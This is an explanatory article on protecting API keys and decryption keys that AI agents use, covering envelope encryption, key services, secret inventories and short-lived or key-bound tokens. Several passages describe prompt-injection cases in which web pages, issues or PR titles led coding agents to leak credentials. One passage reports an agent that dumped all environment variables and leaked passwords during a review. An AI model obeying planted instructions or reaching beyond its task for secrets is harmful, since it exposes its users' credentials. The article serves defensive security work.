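# Managing decryption keys and stored secrets that AI agents can use

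## Secrets, decryption keys and what an agent adds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions or services such as a shell, a database or a web API. Most tools need proof that the caller has permission, usually a secret, which is a password, API key, token, private key or other value that grants access to a service. Operators commonly store these secrets encrypted and decrypt them when a tool runs, so they must decide where to keep the decryption keys and which programs may use them. This problem is older than agents, and most of the systems for handling it come from ordinary cloud computing.

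Many of these secrets are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them, from any machine. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for tying agents' credentials to hardware, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of those servers, 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access without giving it a password.

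### Data at rest and data in use

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes hardware protection for running programs, distinguishes three states of data in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Data is at rest in storage, in transit when it crosses a network, and in use while a program processes it. Encryption at rest protects data only in storage.

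To use an encrypted secret, a program must at some point obtain either the plaintext or a service performed with it. For example, when a tool calls a web API with a stored API key, the service at the other end checks the value it receives and can't use the ciphertext. Either the tool decrypts the key and puts it in the request, or another program does this and passes back the answer. Similarly, a process that needs a signature from a private key either signs with the key in its own memory or asks something else for the signature.

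Encryption at rest protects data from a thief who takes only the disk, but it does much less against most other attackers. Simon Willison's *Encryption At Rest* summarizes the security engineer Scott Arciszewski's view that disk encryption defeats someone who obtains a drive while it is switched off, and does little more. A running system has the key loaded and will decrypt data for anyone who can make it run a query. Montana State University's *Insecure Cryptographic Storage* gives the example of a database that encrypts card numbers and decrypts them automatically on request. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the web application connected to it can retrieve every card number unencrypted, without needing the key.

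Arciszewski gives a subtler example. Someone who can write to a shared database but has no key may still get the application to decrypt another customer's record, because the application doesn't check whose ciphertext it is decrypting. An encryption context, a set of non-secret facts such as the owner's identifier that must match before decryption succeeds, can prevent this. Security engineers call such an application a confused deputy, meaning a program that an outsider induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Agents are unusually prone to the same failure.

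### Envelope encryption with one API key

Suppose a company's agent creates invoices through a billing service, and the company's server stores the one API key this requires. Envelope encryption protects the API key with two more keys. A data key encrypts the API key, and a master key encrypts the data key. Vendors often call the data key a data encryption key (DEK) and the master key a key encryption key (KEK).

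Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the order of operations. On writing:

1. The server generates a data key.
2. It encrypts the API key with the data key.
3. It sends the data key to the service that holds the master key, which returns an encrypted copy.
4. It stores the encrypted API key and the encrypted data key together, and erases the plaintext data key from memory.

On reading:

1. The server fetches both ciphertexts from the database.
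2. It sends the encrypted data key to the master key's service, which checks that the server has permission and returns the data key in plaintext.
3. It decrypts the API key with the data key.
4. It makes the billing request and erases both plaintext values.

If *s* is the API key, *d* the data key and *m* the master key, the database holds Encrypt(*d*, *s*) and Encrypt(*m*, *d*), and neither is any use without *m*. AWS's *Generate data keys* describes a variant in which the key service generates the data key and returns two copies, one plain and one encrypted, and reading works as before.

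With two layers of keys, the master key can stay in one guarded place while the encrypted data keys are stored with the data. Moving to a new master key also takes less work, since the operator only has to re-encrypt the short data keys. The second layer is optional for something as small as an API key. Google's key service accepts up to 64 KiB directly, so it could encrypt the API key without a data key, though the service would then handle the secret itself.

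The scheme does not protect the API key once the server has decrypted it. AWS advises customers to remove the plaintext data key from memory as soon as possible, which shortens the exposure but does not end it. The API key must also stay in plaintext at least until the server sends it.

### Key services, brokers and enclaves

An operator can encrypt the master key under another key, and that key under another, but as AWS puts it, "eventually, one key must remain in plaintext". Cloud systems usually keep that key in a key management service (KMS), which encrypts and decrypts on request without releasing its master keys. AWS's KMS does not store or track data keys after issuing them.

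Large KMS providers keep master keys in hardware security modules. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines such a module as a physical device that safeguards keys and performs cryptographic processing. AWS states that the modules in its KMS decrypt a master key only in their own volatile memory, for the few milliseconds an operation takes, and that its staff cannot export master keys. These assurances cover the master key, but a caller with permission still gets the data key back in plaintext.

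A broker is a trusted component that uses or issues secrets on the agent's behalf. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent names a connection, such as "billing", and the broker adds the API key to the outgoing request. The authors work at Corvic AI and were testing their company's product.

An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host system should be unable to read. The term can refer to a protected part of a single application, as in Intel's SGX, or a whole confidential virtual machine, as in AMD's SEV-SNP. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as an environment in which outsiders cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code.

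Attestation is signed hardware evidence of which code is running in an enclave. A remote party can check the evidence before trusting the enclave. One use listed in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a manufacturer's service that releases a decryption key to a device only after the device passes the check.

### What an agent changes

In an ordinary billing service, a programmer writes the code that fetches the API key, and a reviewer can read that code. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts traditional software, whose workflow developers largely fix in advance, with agents, where a model chooses the next step based on the task and its input. That input often includes web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote.

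That opens the way to prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads as data causes it to follow an outsider's instructions. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, argue that prompt injection has no meaningful counterpart in microservices, the small single-purpose programs that make up many cloud applications. A microservice checks each call against a typed interface and a scoped credential. An agent's limits are set partly in ordinary language, in its instructions and conversation, and the model has no syntactic way to tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one. The attacker doesn't need to log in, because the agent already has. Hiding the secret from the agent is only a partial defense. Kenney and colleagues concede that, in their own design, an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that its permissions allow. The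 agent in the billing example could send false invoices without seeing the API key.

Agents also start other programs, as when a coding agent runs shell commands and scripts or installs packages. On most systems these subprocesses inherit the agent's environment variables and can open the same files. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines this in skills, which are bundles of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The instructions enter the model's context while the scripts inherit access to local credential stores, so a reviewer who looks at only one of them can miss a leak that depends on both. Safeguards that run inside the agent's own process are weak protection here, because content that subverts the agent can subvert them too. *Agent Authenticator* identifies this failure across several publicly analyzed incidents.

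A conventional application confines a secret to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. Once a secret enters an agent's context, copies may end up in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, according to Kenney and colleagues. Engineers built most of these to retain and retrieve information, so finding and deleting every copy is hard. Some copies also leave the machine. *SlotGuard* (2026), a design for stripping private values from transcripts, assumes that the company running the model does its job honestly but may retain prompts and tool outputs. Strong encryption of the original secret does not protect any of these copies. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, advises that "Agents should never treat secrets as normal text."

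Researchers seem to have studied the credentials themselves much less than prompt injection. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on agent security, and their table of defenses lists only one representative work under credential management.

### Four adversaries

How much any of these components helps depends on where the attacker starts. Four starting points cover most of the cases that matter for stored secrets.

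An attacker who controls text the agent reads, such as a web page, a support ticket or a tool description, may have no account or code on any machine involved. Kim and colleagues consider this the most constrained of their attackers and also a highly realistic one. The attacker's reach is whatever the agent can read or do. Encryption at rest does not stop this attacker, because the system decrypts the data in response to the agent's own authorized request.

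Malicious code on the same machine can read the files and environment variables open to the account it runs under, without having to persuade the model of anything. It may arrive in a package that the agent installed or in a skill's script. If it finds a bearer secret, the attacker can use that secret from somewhere else long after the code is gone. Someone who writes a malicious web page can also run code on the machine if a prompt injection gets the agent to execute a command.

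An intruder may have only a copy of the database that holds the secrets, or may control the running server. Kubernetes' *Encrypting Confidential Data at Rest*, documentation for a widely used system that runs software across many machines, says that encryption with a key kept on the server protects against a stolen database but not against an intruder on the server, who can read the key from a configuration file. If the master key is in a KMS, according to the same documentation, an attacker would need to compromise both the database and the KMS provider. This slightly overstates the protection, because the server needs its own credential to call the KMS, as the documentation later acknowledges. An intruder who controls the server can use that credential to request decryptions without breaking into the KMS.

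The operator of the host controls the physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on it. The operator may be a cloud company, one of its employees, or an outsider who has taken over its management systems. They can read any virtual machine memory that hardware does not protect, including secrets in use. According to *Confidential computing* (2025), a technology brief from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cryptography can secure storage and transmission effectively, but processing data on systems managed by a cloud provider "remains a core challenge".

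Enclaves are an expensive defense, meant mainly to protect secrets from the operator, the most powerful of the four adversaries. Forough and colleagues stress that enclaves do not stop a prompt injection from leading an agent to leak a secret through its own outputs or tool calls. They may therefore give no protection against the least powerful adversary, who relies on prompt injection.

### Three questions for any arrangement

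The same three questions apply to every arrangement for storing secrets: who holds the ciphertext, who can cause a decryption, and who sees the plaintext? The table gives the answers for the illustrative billing key, first with the master key in a file on the server and then with it in a KMS.

| Question | Master key in a file on the server | Master key in a KMS |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the ciphertext? | The server's database and its backups, and anyone who copies them | The same |
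| Who can cause a decryption? | Anyone with the file and a copy of the database, on any machine; anyone who can get the server to run the billing tool | Anyone who can call the KMS with the server's permission; anyone who can get the server to run the billing tool |
| Who sees the plaintext? | The server while the tool runs, and every place the tool copies the key to | The same |

Moving the master key changes only the answer about decryption, and only in part. An intruder with a stolen file and database can decrypt the secrets on their own machine with no time limit, whereas an intruder who depends on the KMS has to keep calling a service that can refuse and log each request. Anyone who can get the server to run the billing tool appears in both columns. If an agent controls the tool, that includes anyone whose web page or email gets the agent to use it.

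## Listing the secrets an agent can already read

An agent on a developer's laptop usually has no account of its own. Heaton (2026) points out in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that the agent runs as the developer, so it can open every file the developer can and reach every server the laptop can. An operator who lists only the secrets they meant to give the agent may miss much of what it can read, so a useful inventory starts with what the developer's account and laptop can access.

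### Five stages of exposure

Kenney and colleagues divide the exposure of a secret into five stages. For the billing key in the earlier illustration, they might run as follows:

1. Introduction: a developer puts the key in a prompt, source file, notebook, tool definition or MCP configuration.
2. Propagation: the agent's software copies the key into the model's context, and from there into its transcripts and other records.
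3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads the agent to disclose or misuse the key.
4. Execution: the billing service accepts the key and does whatever its permissions allow, such as deleting records.
5. Persistence: the key keeps working after the session ends, on machines the company doesn't control.

Operators can prevent introduction and propagation by designing systems so that keys never enter the model's context or the agent's runtime, where they could be copied. Execution depends on the key's permissions, and persistence depends on how long the key stays valid, which is often years. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) states that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

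The chain describes secrets that pass through the model, but malicious code on the same machine can also take secrets that don't. The inventory therefore has to cover every secret the agent's account can read, including those the agent has no use for.

### Taking the inventory

The same steps work on a laptop, a build server (a machine that automatically tests and packages code) and a hosted agent, although some of the places to check will be empty.

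1. Open a session the way the agent gets one, with the same account, container and launcher. A separate terminal may have different variables.
2. List the environment variables in that session, in the parent process that started it, and in a child process such as a shell command or an MCP server.
3. Search the project folder, including files that git ignores, and the repository's history.
4. Search the home directory for the credential files of cloud, package and code-hosting tools, and for the agent's own settings and MCP configuration.
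5. On a cloud machine, check whether the session can reach the metadata service, an internal address that gives a virtual machine credentials for its own cloud identity.
6. Search chat transcripts, logs and agent memory for common token formats and for further copies of the secrets already found.
7. For each secret, record the service, owner, permissions, expiry date, every location and the way to replace it.

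A script should search for the secrets and print their names and counts, but not their values. If the model searches and prints what it finds, the transcript will contain another copy of each secret. Kenney and colleagues took the precaution of limiting their output when they tested their company's vault, reporting only counts and yes-or-no results. They also note that pattern matching can miss unfamiliar credential formats, and that a timed-out metadata request shows only that the service was unreachable during that run.

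The table shows what to expect in each place. "No one" means the file holds plaintext, so any program that can open the file can read the secret once the computer has unlocked its disk.

| Place | Who decrypts the secret | How long the plaintext remains |
|---|---|---|
| Project files, such as `.env` | No one | Until someone deletes the file, and longer in git history and backups |
| Environment variables | The launcher, secrets manager or build platform, before the agent starts | Until the process exits |
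| Parent and child processes | The same program; each child normally inherits a copy | Until the last process with a copy exits, which may be after the agent stops |
| Credential files | No one, unless the tool uses the operating system's keychain, which decrypts on request | In a plain file, until someone deletes it; from a keychain, while a program holds the value in memory |
| Cloud metadata service | No one; the cloud provider issues a temporary credential to any process that can reach the service | Until the credential expires, though the process can request another |
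| MCP configuration | No one; the MCP client reads the file and passes the value to the server | On disk until someone edits the file, and in memory while the server runs |
| Chat transcripts | No one for a plain local file; the provider's storage system for a hosted copy | Until the tool, its user or the provider deletes the transcript |
| Logs | The logging system, for anyone with permission to read them | Until the retention period ends |
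| Agent memory | The memory store, each time the agent loads an entry | Until someone deletes the entry; meanwhile it can enter new conversations |

A laptop is likely to have something in almost every row except the metadata service. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a security vendor's study of 14 AI tools, found that many store their own credentials as plaintext at predictable paths in the home directory. Transcripts deserve as much attention as credential files. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Assistant Creating a Perfect Blueprints for Attackers* reports that researchers who monitored the local logs of Claude's command-line tool for 24 hours found API keys, GitHub tokens, cloud access keys and database connection strings containing passwords.

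A build server holds fewer personal files, but its secrets often carry broader permissions. The build platform stores them encrypted, decrypts them for a job and commonly passes them to the job as environment variables. The plaintext may last only a few minutes, but any program in the job may be able to read it in that time. The inventory should also record who can start each job, because on a public project a stranger may be able to start one by opening an issue or proposing a change.

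The operator can often inspect a hosted agent only from inside its session, by checking the session's variables, any mounted folder of secrets and access to the metadata service. The operator has to ask the provider about the rest, including how long it keeps transcripts and memory, and whether the agent's workspace persists between tasks.

### How many secrets leak

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a project) made in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The count includes every detected string, many of which may never have worked or may no longer work, and the company has a commercial interest in large numbers. GitGuardian uses a machine-learning filter to discard harmless strings, and it reprocessed its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable. It also added 105 detectors in 2025. If it didn't apply those to earlier years when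 reprocessing, some of the growth reflects better detection.

Public commits grew by about 43% over the same year, faster than the secrets in them, so secrets per commit fell slightly. The total rose because people published much more code, increasingly with AI tools.

The evidence that coding agents make leaks more likely is mixed. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the 2025 commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But from April those commits were about twice as long on average, so each one had more chances to include a secret. By December their leak rate had fallen to the human level, about 13 secrets per 1,000 commits. The comparison relies on the co-author line, so it misses agents' work that developers didn't label.

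MCP configuration files contained 24,008 of the unique secrets that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2025. The company confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. The most common working types included Google API keys and database connection strings. The rest aren't necessarily safe, because GitGuardian can't check many kinds of secret. The count also excludes private repositories and laptops, where most such files presumably stay. GitGuardian partly blames official setup guides, several of which tell users to put an API key directly in the configuration file or on the command line.

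Those figures describe secrets that people published by accident. An attack on Nx, a widely used tool for building software, gives some idea of what a thief can find on the machines themselves. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner (2025) explains that in August 2025 attackers stole the project's publishing token from a build workflow that gave text from outsiders the repository's permissions. They used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours. On each machine that installed one, the malicious code searched for credentials and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository.

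GitGuardian (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and about half of the secrets still worked when it checked. The number of developers' machines affected is uncertain. GitGuardian's summary refers to 1,079 "compromised developer systems", and *Agent Authenticator* repeats the figure as developer machines, but it is a count of repositories. One machine could have produced more than one repository, and the code also ran in build pipelines, according to *s1ngularity* (2025) by the cloud security company Wiz.

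The malicious code also tried to use AI tools already on the machine to find sensitive files. According to GitGuardian, the tools produced the requested list on 95 of the 366 systems where the code tried this, and some refused outright. Wiz reports success in "hundreds of cases", and neither account explains the difference. Refusals gave only partial protection, because the code also searched common locations itself.

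The theft is also an example of persistence. Two days later, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 5,500 of these repositories, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 were valid.

A later worm, Shai-Hulud 2, spread through packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. GitGuardian analyzed the larger sample of data that the worm collected from 6,943 machines, 59% of which were build servers. It found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches, so an inventory that stops at the first copy will usually miss several others.

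GitGuardian gives conflicting figures for the share of machines that held more than ten secrets. Its full report gives about 30%, while its web summary, *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), gives 44%. The summary's machine-by-machine distribution supports the higher figure. Both figures probably understate the problem for agents, since the worm did not search agent memory folders. Attackers have continued to look for the same material. The Hacker News (2026) reports that compromised packages of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to AI models, collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and API tokens.

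### Moving secrets into environment variables

Many projects keep their secrets in a plaintext file named `.env`. Infisical's *Your AI Coding Agent Is Reading Your .env File* (2026) warns that agents read such files like any others and send the contents to the model's provider. Infisical, which sells a secrets manager, recommends fetching secrets when an application starts and passing them in as environment variables. It argues that this will "remove the agent's access path entirely" because an agent can read project files but has no direct access to the variables of a running process.

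Infisical doesn't report testing its warning about `.env` files, but others have documented the problem. Heaton describes a test by the security company Adversa AI in which GitHub's Copilot CLI, running in a mode that doesn't ask before each step, read a web page containing hidden instructions. Within 28 seconds, the contents of a `.env.prod` file, where many projects keep production passwords, had reached the testers' server. One model followed the instructions in half of the attempts, and two others refused. GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability.

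Removing the file would have stopped that leak, and it also prevents a developer from committing the file by accident. The rest of Infisical's claim holds only if the agent and the application are properly separated. An agent that starts the application itself, as coding agents often do to run tests, can use the same launcher to start another program, which will receive the same secrets. Using separate terminals doesn't fully solve this, because on Linux a program can ordinarily read the starting environment of other processes under the same account.

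On build servers, the secrets are often in the agent's own environment. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports on research that the security company Novee presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Novee found flaws in the three vendors' own repositories, under default configurations, that could let an attacker steal credentials through a single untrusted GitHub issue. Two vendor advisories that credit Novee describe such flaws in more detail.

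OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists Google's April 2026 advisory on its coding agent, Gemini CLI, as *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The advisory credits Pillar Security. When Gemini CLI ran without a person present, it automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings and variables from it, including `.env` files. A stranger who supplied the folder's contents could run their own code on the build server. The `.env` file was the attacker's way in, and any secrets the job already held were at risk. In a mode that approves every action automatically, Gemini CLI also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands. Version 0.39.1 requires explicit trust before loading the files and enforces the list.

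Anthropic's flaw, which was not specific to build servers, was in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316*, Anthropic had approved all of huggingface.co in advance, where anyone can upload files. Someone who got untrusted text into a session could use the site to secretly send out files and environment variables that Claude Code could access. GitLab's copy of the advisory lists every version from 0.2.54 up to the fix in 2.1.163 as affected.

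Both fixes closed particular routes to the agent's environment but left the secrets in it, so an attacker who finds another route will reach the same variables. *Agent Authenticator* describes a separate 2026 case in which a crafted title on a proposed code change led several agents on build servers to leak repository secrets. It lists keeping those secrets in the agents' environment as part of the root cause.

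An agent may also expose the secrets in its environment without an attacker. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The headline presents this as the agent's own confession, and a model's account of its actions is weaker evidence than a log. The behavior is plausible, though, since listing every variable is a normal way to diagnose a missing setting.

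Secrets can also move from variables back into files. A security professional at ironPeak describes passing database passwords and API keys to commands as environment variables and approving those commands when Claude Code asked. Claude Code saved the approved commands, including the secrets, in a settings file that the security professional later committed to a repository.

Apiiro, a security company, searched public GitHub for the same mistake. It found 1,122 secrets in these local settings files and another 1,160 in git history, shared settings and stored chat transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Smith's *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (2026) gives Apiiro's total as 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, 257 more than the sum of InfoQ's two figures.

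Environment variables keep a secret from an agent if the application runs under another account or in another container and the agent can't use the login that fetches the secret. Without that separation, an inventory should count every variable as readable.

### A worked inventory

In this invented example, a coding agent on a developer's laptop maintains the company's billing software. The inventory finds six secrets.

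| Secret | Where the inventory found it | Who decrypts it | How long the plaintext remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production database password | `.env.prod`, left over from debugging | No one | Until someone deletes the file | Remove |
| Test database password | A saved command in the agent's settings, and git history | No one | Indefinitely in git history | Replace with a new password for each temporary test database |
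| GitHub token for all the developer's repositories | Environment variable set by a shell profile | No one; the profile is a plaintext file | In the file until someone edits it, and in each process until it exits | Replace with a short-lived token for one repository |
| npm publishing token | Credential file in the home directory | No one | Until someone deletes the file | Replace with publishing from the build server, without a stored token |
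| Billing service API key | MCP configuration | No one | On disk until someone edits the file | Move behind a broker |
| Model provider's API key | Keychain, then an environment variable | The operating system, when the launcher asks | Until the agent and its child processes exit | Move behind a broker |

The company should deal with the test password first, even though it protects the least valuable data. Anyone with a copy of the repository may have the password, so the company has to revoke it as well as delete the saved command. The production password is the most dangerous of the six, but it is the easiest to deal with because the agent doesn't need it for its work. If the developer needs it again, they can fetch it from an account that the agent cannot use.

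The npm token can be deleted because the registry can accept proof of identity from the build platform instead. The Nx team made this change after its token was stolen, and it now also requires a person to approve each release.

In this example, the billing service and the model provider offer only long-lived keys, so the company moves those keys behind a broker instead of replacing them with short-lived ones. The keychain encrypts the model provider's key, but the launcher put the key in the agent's environment at startup, so every shell command inherited a copy.

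After the changes, the developer runs the inventory again from the same kind of session. The GitHub token still appears among the environment variables, and a prompt injection could still expose it, but the token now expires after an hour and gives access to only one repository.

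## Replacing stored secrets with short-lived tokens and keys that cannot be copied

The GitHub token at the end of the worked inventory expires after an hour, so something has to request a new one each hour, and GitHub has to issue it. Whether an operator can stop storing a secret depends mostly on which credentials the service accepts. Someone has to store a static key if the service accepts nothing else, but the agent's machine may not need a long-lived secret if the service accepts proof of the caller's identity.

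AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and GitHub all issue short-lived tokens, according to *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft specification from the SANS Institute, a security training organization. In what Hartman calls minting, a trusted program uses a long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived one and gives the agent only the short-lived one. Hartman prefers minting to a proxy that makes each call for the agent, though others dispute that choice. Many smaller services offer neither minting nor OAuth, which is why many MCP tools ask for API keys, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025).

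### Who proves what to whom

Workload identity gives a running program an identity based on where and how it runs, so the program needs no password to begin with. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE runs a helper program on each machine (confusingly, its name for this helper is "agent"). SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the sequence:

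1. The helper proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for example with an identity document that AWS supplies to each virtual machine.
2. The server checks the document with AWS and gives the helper an identity of its own.
3. A program on the machine asks the helper for an identity.
4. The helper asks the operating system about the program, such as which user account it runs under, and compares the answers with entries that an administrator registered earlier.
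5. If they match, the helper gives the program a signed identity document to show to other services.

The identity is only as specific as the registered entry. If the entry names just a user account, every script that an AI agent starts under that account can get the same identity.

Many outside services don't recognize a company's internal identities, so the program has to exchange its identity for a credential they accept. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to do this, called OAuth token exchange. The agent's software sends an authorization server a token that identifies the user and, optionally, a second token that identifies the agent. It also specifies the service it needs to call. The server checks this information and returns a new token for that service. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute. If it identifies both the user and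 the agent, the service can distinguish an agent acting for Alice from Alice herself.

The exchange normally leaves the original token valid, so a thief who already has the user's broader token can still use it. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server doesn't check which program is making the request, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. Support for the standard is uneven. Posta explains in *Agentgateway adds token exchange, jwt-assertion, and Entra OBO* that Microsoft's Entra ID, a login service that many companies use, has its own flow for the same purpose.

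GitHub's version relies on a GitHub App, an integration that an organization installs on its repositories. The operator's server signs a short statement with the App's private key and sends it to GitHub, which checks the signature and returns a token that expires after an hour. The server can ask for particular repositories and permissions, but if it names no repositories, the token covers every repository the installation can access.

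For cloud storage, Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) walks through a demonstration in which Alice asks an agent to summarize files on AWS:

1. The agent gives a gateway a signed token showing that it acts for Alice.
2. The gateway works out which folders both Alice and the agent may read.
3. It asks AWS for temporary credentials under an existing role, and attaches a session policy that limits them to those folders.
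4. AWS returns credentials that last 15 minutes in the demonstration, and the agent uses them to read the files.

AWS then checks every request against both the role and the session policy. Red Hat concludes that a bug in the gateway can't grant more access than the session policy allows. But the gateway writes the session policy, so a bug could make it too broad. Only the role would then limit access, so the operator should keep the role narrow too.

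Databases usually expect a username and password, and a secrets manager can create these on demand. Lynch and Panchal's *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets* describes how this works with Vault, HashiCorp's secrets manager. The user signs in, and the agent exchanges the user's token for one that identifies both the user and the agent. The agent's database tool sends this token to Vault. Vault checks which groups the user belongs to, creates a temporary database account with matching permissions, and gives the tool the account's username and password. However, the tool can't get new credentials when Vault is down.

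A short-lived token can still grant more access than the agent requested. In Lynch and Panchal's sample exchange, the agent asks for permission to read products but receives a token, valid for about 85 minutes, that also lets it list, write and delete them.

### What a factor of 8,640 hides

Suppose an operator replaces a key every 90 days. A thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for another 45 days on average. If the operator used a token that lasts 15 minutes instead, the thief could use the stolen token for an average of seven and a half minutes.

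The damage may shrink by far less. Suppose the token gives access to a table of 40,000 customer records and the attacker's script copies 100 a second, so copying the whole table takes 400 seconds. If the attacker steals the token halfway through its life, it still has 450 seconds left, which is enough to copy the whole table, just as with the 90-day key. Attacks on agents can be this fast. The leak in the Copilot CLI test described earlier took 28 seconds. Hartman concedes that even a short-lived token can allow significant damage.

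Expiry also doesn't undo what the attacker did with the token. If the token's permissions include creating users or adding login keys, the attacker can use it to create a credential that outlasts the token. An attacker who still controls the agent doesn't need such a credential, since the agent will soon receive another token.

Expiry helps most with copies that people find later, in a transcript, a log or a backup. In the Nx theft, an attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to expose private repositories two days after the first attack. One-hour tokens would have expired by then, though they wouldn't have prevented the original theft. GitGuardian writes that in breaches during 2026, attackers exploited leaked secrets faster than defenders could replace them. The company sells leak detection, but its observation is a reason to use tokens that expire even if nobody notices the leak. The factor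 of 8,640 may be too low for many companies, because it assumes they replace their keys every 90 days, and GitGuardian's retest of old secrets suggests that many don't.

### Tokens bound to a key

Most short-lived tokens are still bearer secrets, so a copy works from any machine until it expires. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth extension, ties a token to a private key that stays with the program using it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, specify the steps:

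1. The program creates a key pair. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key along with a short proof that it has signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server ties the token to that public key.
3. For every later request, the program signs a new proof. This covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks that the proof fits the request and that its key matches the token's.

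Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign the proof. Stealing an old proof as well doesn't help much, because each proof works for only one address and the service should accept it for no more than a few minutes. But the proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so an attacker who intercepts a fresh proof might be able to reuse it at the same address with different contents, unless the service rejects proof identifiers it has already received.

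DPoP is much weaker against malicious code on the same machine. If the private key is in a file or in the agent's memory, the code can copy it together with the token, a risk that Hartman acknowledges. The program can keep the key in secure hardware that prevents copying, but the code may still be able to use the hardware to sign proofs. According to Fett and colleagues, an attacker in this position can keep producing valid proofs while the program is online and use them from another device. The attacker can also sign proofs dated in the future and save them for later. A service can prevent the use of proofs signed in advance by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied.

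A key stored in hardware cannot be copied, so an attacker who wants to use it must stay on the machine, or at least keep a connection to it. Hardware storage does not protect against prompt injection, because the agent's own software signs whatever request the attacker has tricked the agent into making.

DPoP also works only if the service checks the proofs. WorkOS, which sells login software, says that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request and that an open-banking standard accepts it as one of two options. MCP recommends this kind of token.

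### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator*, the November 2026 proposal cited earlier for some figures and incidents, combines DPoP with ideas from passkeys. A passkey is a key pair that a person uses to sign in to one website, often with the private key in secure hardware. The browser lets the key sign only for that site, so a fake banking site can't obtain a signature that the real bank would accept. Passkeys require a human gesture each time, so an agent working alone can't use them.

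In *Agent Authenticator*, a separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs on the agent's behalf. The authenticator runs with different privileges from the agent, which the design treats as untrusted. It creates a different key for each service, so the agent's GitHub key does not work at npm. A key lasts for one task in the cloud, or on a laptop until its authorization expires or someone revokes it.

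The runtime, the software that launches the agent and controls its network connections, does the browser's job. It takes the service's address, or origin, from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request an action but can't choose the address that goes into the signature. If a prompt injection sends the agent to an imitation of GitHub, the authenticator has no key for that address. The check doesn't help if the injection makes the agent do something harmful on the real GitHub.

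Mandates are meant to limit that second kind of harm. A mandate is a statement that a person signs with their own passkey. It specifies which services the agent may use its key with, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission ends. It also states how well the hardware must protect the key and whether the agent may pass a narrower version of the mandate to another agent.

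The full sequence runs as follows:

1. The authenticator creates a key for the service and produces evidence of how the machine protects it.
2. A person reads a plain-language version of the mandate, on the laptop or on their phone, and signs it. The service stores the agent's public key and links it to the person's account.
3. When the agent wants to act, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate.
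4. If the action needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the person's device. Their signature covers that action only, so the agent can't reuse it.
5. The authenticator signs the details of the action, the service's address, a one-time challenge from the service and a counter that rises with each use.
6. The service verifies all of this and issues a short-lived token that DPoP ties to the agent's key. If the counter hasn't risen, someone may have cloned the key, and the service revokes it.

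Different machines protect keys in different ways, and each vendor has its own format for proving it. The design reduces these to four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity |
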